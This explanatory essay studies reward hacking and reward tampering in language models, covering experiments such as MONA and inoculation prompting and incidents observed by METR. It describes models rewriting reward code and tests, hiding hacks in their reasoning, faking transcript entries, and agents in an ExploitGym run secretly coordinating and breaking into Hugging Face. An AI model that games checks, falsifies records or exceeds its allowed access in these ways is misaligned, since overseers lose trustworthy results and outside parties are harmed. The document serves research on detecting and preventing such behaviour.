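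His definition of a reward optimiser suggests a test that would distinguish the two views. Experimenters would let a trained system choose between getting reward without finishing a task and finishing the task without getting reward. A system that pursues reward should reliably choose the first option in many kinds of task, without having been taught to do so by instructions or demonstrations. It should also interfere with the reward process when that is the way to get more reward.

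Most reports of reward hacking don't show whether the model is pursuing reward. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code gets reward whether it is pursuing reward, trying to pass tests or following a learned habit. Its written reasoning may not help much either. "To get a higher reward, I should do this" could express a goal, but it could also be a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of how AI systems talk in its training texts. A better test would be to tell the model, without further training, that its score now comes from a different file. A model that pursues reward should turn to that file, while one with a habit of editing tests should continue to do so.

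### Models that edited their own reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model would tamper with its own reward. They first trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. An early task let it please users by echoing their political views, and a later one let it alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then gave it a task it had not been trained on, in which it could see and edit the code that calculated its reward.

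The model rewrote that code in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials, and in some of these it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A comparison model that had not been through the series never tampered. Retraining the model to stop gaming the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

Turner counts the rarity as evidence for his view, since the model had access to an obviously vulnerable reward function and almost never tampered with it. The result does give his view some support. The comparison model is evidence against it, because it shows that practice at mild gaming can make a model more willing to tamper. But a general tendency to make results look good would explain the increase just as well as a desire for reward would. The task also didn't force a choice between reward and finished work. Cohen and colleagues' argument is about a far better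 planner than any model of 2024, so it doesn't predict frequent tampering in this experiment.

The experiment also bears on the 2019 dispute because the reward function was a file the model could edit, much like the settings file in the office. Nobody had labelled editing it as a special kind of action, and the model had learned to edit files for ordinary reasons. However, the model was not a current-RF planner, and its training did not give it the protection that the theorem describes.

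### Optimising one step at a time

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the clearest case of an idea from this theory being tried on language models. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get reward it shouldn't have. The researchers wanted a method that works even when the overseer can't recognise the hack.

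Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains the action at step i on only two quantities:

rᴵ(i) + rᴬ(i).

The agent is trained on the immediate reward for each action and on the overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's judgement instead of from their outcomes.

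In the first experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The test score depends only on whether the tests are valid and correct, not on how well they cover the problem, and it has a tenth of the weight of the code score. If the model writes ten varied tests and its code passes 60% of them, its total is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. If it writes the same trivial test ten times, its code can pass them all, for a total of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary training therefore favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the 0.1 that it earns in either case, so the model gains nothing by writing tests that are easier to pass.

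This defence works whether or not the model pursues reward, so Turner's objection applies less to MONA than to the 2019 theorem. A model that pursues reward gets no extra reward at the first step for making the second step easy. If training only builds habits, success at the second step never strengthens the habit of writing trivial tests.

### Three environments

The researchers trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in two environments with two steps each, and much simpler agents in a grid that allowed longer plans. They used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA, except for the approval scores they added in the grid.

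| Environment | Intended behaviour | What ordinary training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Varied tests and a correct program | Ten copies of a trivial test and a program that only passes it |
| Summarising a loan application, then deciding on it | A decision that ignores nationality | A summary that secretly conveys nationality |
| Pushing a box into a hole watched by a camera | One box in the hole | One box in front of the camera, then both boxes in the hole |

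In the coding environment, the hack appeared after about 500 training steps. Asked to sort a list, the ordinarily trained model wrote ten tests that all used the same list, already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither model saw. Both models tried the hack during training, so MONA's better test results did not come just from failing to discover it.

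This environment was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that training could improve it. They think this affected what the model explored and learned, in ways that are hard to determine.

The loan environment was designed to give the model an incentive to hide information. The correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality (accept if Welsh, reject if English), but it agreed with their finances (accept if income covered expenses, otherwise reject) in only 70% of cases. Correct decisions received a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model first summarised the application, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It then made the decision from the summary alone.

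The ordinarily trained model scored well above 0.4 without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants. To check this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, keeping the same decision as the correct one. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed at about 0.4.

The monitor may not have taught the model to conceal what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

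The camera experiment comes closest to the tampering in the formal models, because the agent corrupts an input to its own reward process. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. With accurate approval, a one-step agent pushed in a single box, while agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. With noisier approval, the one-step agent often failed to do the task. Agents that planned a few more steps ahead did better, up to the point where they could also find out how to block the camera.

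One agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. This is useful evidence because a method that works only on agents that have never found the hack wouldn't help much with a model trained on text about reward hacking.

### What the theorem covers

The researchers explain these results with a causal influence diagram. Like Everitt and Hutter, they look for paths of arrows from a decision to a reward, using a criterion from *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run from each action through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, an action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from those states to a reward that counts for that action.

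A MONA agent has no incentive to set up a hack for later, but it does have an incentive to control its present approval, for instance by persuading a human rater that a bad action will turn out well. The proof covers only incentives, and the researchers say it doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. A short-sighted agent might take the first step of one by chance. A language model might also have acquired a character earlier in training that leads it to hack even when the reward doesn't encourage it.

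An agent that plans further ahead doesn't always earn more. In a small counterexample, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91.

MONA doesn't require designers to list the actions that count as tampering, so it avoids the labels the commenter objected to in 2019. But designers still have to divide the agent's behaviour into steps small enough to judge, and keep the approval from depending on what actually happens.

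The researchers tested what happens when the second separation fails. In the loan environment, they replaced the overseer's forecast with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made a decision. The result of that decision became the approval. The hack returned, and the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed copy, although it was no longer coordinating with its later self. A similar but less visible problem could arise if an overseer asks a prediction market how a loan decision will turn out. Traders may notice the hidden signal and forecast a high score, and the overseer will then unknowingly approve the hack.

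The first separation is harder to maintain as tasks get more complicated. MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside one step. Instead of writing trivial tests in the coding environment, the model could have written a program that listed the expected answer to each test. A chatbot can also use a single reply to tell a user what he wants to hear. The researchers consider such hacks easier to catch than plans spread over many steps, and advise designers to use the largest step that they can still evaluate accurately. But a step short enough to evaluate may be too short for anyone to tell what it is for, and evaluators would then have to guess whether to approve it.

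### The cost in performance

The drawback of MONA is that the agent doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. The researchers give the example of the 37th move that AlphaGo, a Go program, played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer who scored moves by how promising they looked would have given it a low score.

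How much performance MONA loses depends on the quality of the forecasts. If the approval equals the value of continuing with the best possible policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the value of continuing as some expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert, so MONA should beat plain imitation. Both results assume exact values and perfect optimisation. In practice, someone has to forecast the value of every step, which could take a lot of work on a long task.

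In January 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. They argued that MONA should be studied early because training against a monitor can teach a capable agent to evade it.

### How much MONA owes to the formal work

*MONA* refers to the formal work in several places. It cites the analysis of incentives in the later version of Everitt and Hutter's reward tampering paper. It takes its diagrams and the criterion in its proof from *Agent Incentives*, which also cites the tampering paper. *MONA* describes decoupled approval as a similar approach with stronger assumptions. The camera grid comes from a toy model Armstrong published in 2015, and the acknowledgements thank Everitt for conversations about applying causal diagrams.

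This shows that the researchers used the theory, though they may not have needed it. They trace the central idea to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that act on an overseer's approval, which predates Everitt's diagrams. The acknowledgement also suggests that the diagrams helped them analyse a method they already had in mind. The theory did let them state precisely which incentives MONA removes and which it leaves. The warning about outcomes also follows from the diagram, because approval that depends on what happens later restores the path that MONA cut.

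*MONA* also treats the recommender system example from *Agent Incentives* as a special case of its method. Kenton and colleagues later criticised that system because it could still adapt to its influence on people. The same criticism would apply to a MONA overseer who learns which actions to approve by studying how the agent's earlier actions turned out. The researchers' experiment with a fixed copy of the model shows that this kind of dependence can do damage.

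### Asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed reward or training examples but changes the instructions that go with them. If the examples contain cheating, the developer adds a request to cheat. After training, the developer removes the request and hopes the model will not cheat without it.

Two groups developed this idea independently in 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked mostly with small open models, while Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When the first group learned of the second, Daniel Tan suggested the name "inoculation prompting", which both groups adopted and used in their papers' titles.

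In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included no added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

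The proposed explanation is that an instruction asking for the behaviour makes it less surprising, so training changes the model less. In a simplified model with a single choice, the push towards a training example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to that example. For an example of cheating, 1 − p is 0.99 if the model would cheat with probability 0.01 under a neutral instruction, but only 0.1 if it would cheat with probability 0.9 when asked to. What the model does learn may also apply only when it is asked to cheat.

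Wichers and colleagues applied the method to reward hacking. They trained Qwen 2 7B, an open model, on Python solutions that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value but failed hidden tests. Adding a request for such code to the training prompts reduced hacking after training and increased the share of correct solutions. With two of the four requests, the model did better than it had before training, even though every training example was a hack. It had probably learned from the examples how to follow instructions and write valid code.

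Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the language C#, worked much worse, so the effect doesn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing. The best requests tended to be those that made the original model misbehave most, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the original model ignored the request. The wording could also matter a great deal. In a mathematics task, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct reduced flattery far more than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

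Tan and colleagues studied a broader danger called emergent misalignment. Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes become misaligned in unrelated conversations, for example by expressing hostility to humanity. Training on examples of reward hacking can also cause this. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the effect for three datasets, including one of reward hacking. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction, so this method doesn't stop the hacking itself.

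Formal models of agents seem to have contributed little to any of this. Wichers and colleagues cite no formal model of agent incentives, though they sketch a mathematical account of how the prompts work. Tan and colleagues build on fine-tuning experiments, including one in which insecure code caused less misalignment when the user asked for it for educational purposes. A causal influence diagram would not have led researchers to the method, because if developers reward a model for passing tests, the diagram is the same whether or not the prompt asks the model to cheat, yet the model learns different things. Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever led to an action fits the result better. He also co-authored an early study of the method in reinforcement learning.

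### Newer tests and their limits

Both original studies fine-tuned models on fixed examples, so they did not test whether inoculation works when a model discovers hacks for itself. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried it in 2025 on reward hacking in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. The paper also reports, citing Anthropic's risk reports, that the company has used inoculation on two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Inoculation is one of the few remedies discussed here that a developer has used on frontier models. But the paper also cites 2026 work by Wong and colleagues, who found that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

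*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a more favourable result for a plain case of reward function tampering. Two small Qwen models had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing an expression in one file, but they could also rewrite the file that checked the answer. When the prompt asked them to use this loophole, both models did so nearly 100% of the time during training. Hacking almost disappeared once the researchers removed the request. This is the easiest case for the method, because the researchers already knew about the loophole and described it in the prompt.

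Other tests found that unwanted behaviour can persist even when an evaluation doesn't reveal it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about being evil. The resulting models were misaligned under various system prompts, including a harmless one. Tan and colleagues had already found that prompting could bring back inoculated traits fairly easily. A short evaluation with the standard prompt could therefore make a model look safer than it is. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, sentences resembling the training instruction can also trigger misalignment, even when they mean the opposite. One response, by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, is to tie the request to a password, which the developer can block when people use the model.

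*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether developers could get the same benefit by teaching the model facts instead of adding instructions. It found that fine-tuning on invented documents did not inoculate models against the broader misalignment that comes from reward hacking. For comparison, the researchers used prompts that listed specific hacks. In one prompt, they asked the model to use these hacks whenever it could and explained that this would help find weak training environments.

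Forbidding hacking in the prompt is the more obvious approach, but it doesn't reliably prevent hacking. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with prompts that ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking, but all four models still learned to hack, and they often hid or disguised it in their written reasoning. One model could still identify the tricks as hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two other puzzles, without further training, and they sometimes cheated even when the prompt explicitly forbade it.

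Inoculation avoids making the model disobey in order to earn its reward, but Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to know the unwanted behaviour beforehand so that they can describe it. MONA doesn't require this, because it removes the reward for preparing a hack whether or not anyone has thought of it. However, inoculation can deal with a hack that takes a single step, such as a program that returns the expected answer, which MONA doesn't prevent. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more willing to misbehave when asked.

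## Observations of frontier systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created an opportunity to cheat to see whether a model would take it. Evaluators have also found models cheating on tests meant only to measure what they could do. These observations are less controlled than an experiment, but nobody arranged them to test a theory of tampering.

### Cheating on capability tests

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and what risks they pose, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a large collection of software tasks and in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, which asked for a faster version of a training program, it cheated every time. In one case, o3 found the answer the scoring program had already calculated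 and returned it instead of doing the calculation itself. METR also saw a model replace the function that evaluated its work with one that always gave full marks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, it answered no every time.

METR thought the rates might differ because models could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks but usually couldn't in the others. Current-RF optimisation requires such access, but o3 wasn't built to rank its plans with the program, so reading it may mainly have helped o3 find ways to cheat. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, which could explain part of the gap.

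A year later, cheating made one measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used trial submissions to learn about hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

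| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model behaved identically in all three cases. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust. The evaluator has to decide which successes were legitimate before the test can produce a number, which is much the same labelling problem that the commenter raised about the agent. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats.

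METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, but said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reviewed METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

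In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

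Fortune (2026) reported early on that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But in August, METR's investigators came to think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

The best evidence for this is that the agents could already produce the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours. But some had read ExploitGym's published paper and code, in which the scorer also checks how an agent obtained the flag. These agents expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used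 the specified weakness. Many agents were also confident that their own task was impossible, which would mean there was no honest solution to steal. They needed to make a flag look honestly obtained, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer judged this.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check. The agents could have submitted the flags they had already worked out, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

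METR also had AI models read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. The models labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

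These percentages are limited evidence because they depend on how the labelling models ranked two motives that nearly all the agents had, and METR had no time to check the labels carefully. METR also says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, the search for Hugging Face credentials began after one agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. Such records might contain a solution, but they might also show how a scorer treats different attempts.

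OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions. Its technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Its shorter account also calls this a primary cause of the incident, but adds that reasoning about the grader kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. The disagreement is therefore partly about which of two mixed motives to call the main one.

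METR's investigation had other limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained false entries created by the agents, though all the ones METR found were small tests. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR's reading is still more likely, because the agents continued after they had the flag, and that evidence doesn't depend on how anyone labelled their reasoning.

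### Whether the agents were pursuing reward

One way to distinguish a model that pursues reward from one with a habit of cheating is to change what it believes about its score and see whether its behaviour changes. The incident came close to such a test by accident. Because the agents believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions, they worked for days on ways to mislead it. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents were responding to a belief about how they would be scored rather than to the actual scoring. Cohen and colleagues would expect roughly this of a planner that cares about its reward signal. However, OpenAI was testing the agents and not training them, so "reward" here can only mean the score they hoped to get.

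Some of their behaviour doesn't fit this explanation. To collect information for others, agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this if it still had a chance of passing. Some of these agents thought they had already lost that chance, and others seem to have wanted to help. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, which might explain why they were willing to help, but METR's investigation did not cover training.

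OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that, during training, had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. Another agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular update time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time there and was also rewarded. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model.

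This part of the history supports Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever led to it. An agent that has earned reward by searching its surroundings for a way round an obstacle will probably do so again. But the same training could teach a model to think about how its work is scored, so this history doesn't show whether the agents were acting from habit or pursuing a goal. Outsiders can't investigate much further, because METR could not run the main model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

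There was also no comparison group. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from these 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This could mean that impossible tasks drive agents to cheat, but longer reasoning time could also contribute, since agents tend to work longest on the hardest tasks and OpenAI found that they were more likely to join the discussion when they had more time to reason. Separating these causes would require giving the same model equal time on solvable and impossible tasks. Telling some agents truthfully that only the flag counted would show how much it mattered that they expected a check.

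OpenAI later ran ExploitGym in preliminary experiments with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. Under these conditions, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This result comes from the developer and does not explain what the model was pursuing, but it shows that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting.

The incident also doesn't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's transcripts covered only those that had found the message board. Of 533 agents that were on the board well before the break-in, over 90% took part in the break-in. But these agents were already exchanging ways to cheat, and copies of one model reading one another's messages are hardly independent cases. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers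 acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The break-in was therefore not a single freak event, but nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for comparison. Outsiders also depend on what companies share. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that its first risk report drew on internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

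### How the cases fit the categories

The definitions of gaming and tampering cover some of these cases well, but others only with difficulty.

| What the agents did or attempted | Closest category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the function that evaluated their work | Reward function tampering | Good |
| Developed ways to falsify the record of their commands, for a scorer to read | Input tampering | Good, though METR found only small tests |
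| Worked out the flag without attacking the software | Specification gaming | Good for the scorer OpenAI used, which accepted any correct flag |
| Extracted a hidden answer or copied a hidden program | Specification gaming | Poor, because they left the scorer alone but intruded somewhere to get the answer |
| Tried to swap the software under attack for an easier version | Input tampering | Poor, because the scorer would correctly report success on the wrong task |
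| Took control of a machine to change the time on a post | Specification gaming | Poor, because the post did show the requested time |
| Broke into Hugging Face to learn about the scorer | None | Poor, because this was preparation for misleading the scorer |

The categories describe how an agent's behaviour leads to its reward, but in the cases that fit them poorly, much of the harm came from what the agents did along the way. The break-in, for example, would have been just as serious if the agents had used what they found to solve their tasks honestly.

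None of the cases is clearly feedback tampering, because ExploitGym's scorer was fixed and did not learn from anyone's feedback. METR found that the agents seldom reasoned about deceiving people, though they often reasoned about getting past automated checks. The lack of clear cases is weak evidence of how models would behave if they learned from a human manager over months, because these tests gave them hardly any chance to influence one.

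OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, but METR found false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be true if the logs accurately recorded what the agents' tools returned and the agents had made the tools return something false. Everitt and Hutter's agent with fake diamonds in its view presents the same problem, since protecting the rule and the log does not help if the information is already false when it reaches them.

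### What the incident means for the objection and the reply

These cases fit the commenter's description of goal-affecting actions. The agents read papers, edited files, ran commands, uploaded data and sent messages, all of which they might also do in honest work. They built their message board from a service that OpenAI had given them for installing software. Nobody could have separated the harmful actions in advance by listing types of command, because the same command could be part of the task or an intrusion, depending on where it was used.

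In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often said that what they were doing was unintended. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In another case, an agent wanted to email a dataset's owner from an account it had no right to use. It asked the other agents for permission and gave up the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering. But ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, and METR describes only one that refused to take part in the break-in at all.

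This complicates the commenter's suspicion that the answer was "sophisticated common sense". The agents had enough common sense to recognise the boundary without anyone labelling their actions, but most of them crossed it, so an agent also needs a reason to act on what it recognises.

Everitt replied that an agent doesn't need labelled actions if it can query its current reward function. If the ExploitGym agents had been current-RF planners with access to OpenAI's actual scorer, they would have learned that a correct flag was enough and submitted the one they had worked out. The break-in would have gained them nothing, but OpenAI would have recorded unsolved tasks as successes. Current-RF optimisation doesn't prevent specification gaming, and here it would have made the gaming easier.

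Suppose the agents had queried the scorer they expected, which read the record of their actions. They would have had no incentive to rewrite that scorer, but still an incentive to falsify the record, because the scorer would have accepted a convincing forgery. Everitt and Hutter's remedy for false inputs is to apply the reward function to what the agent believes happened. The rule would then be "obtain the flag through the specified weakness". The agents knew they hadn't done that, so a plan to forge the record or to submit the flag they had worked out would have scored zero.

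The theory therefore identifies a suitable remedy for each kind of cheating, without anyone listing forbidden commands. But these agents had no separate planner where OpenAI could have put such a rule. They tried to satisfy the scorer described in ExploitGym's published paper and code, but OpenAI was running a different one.
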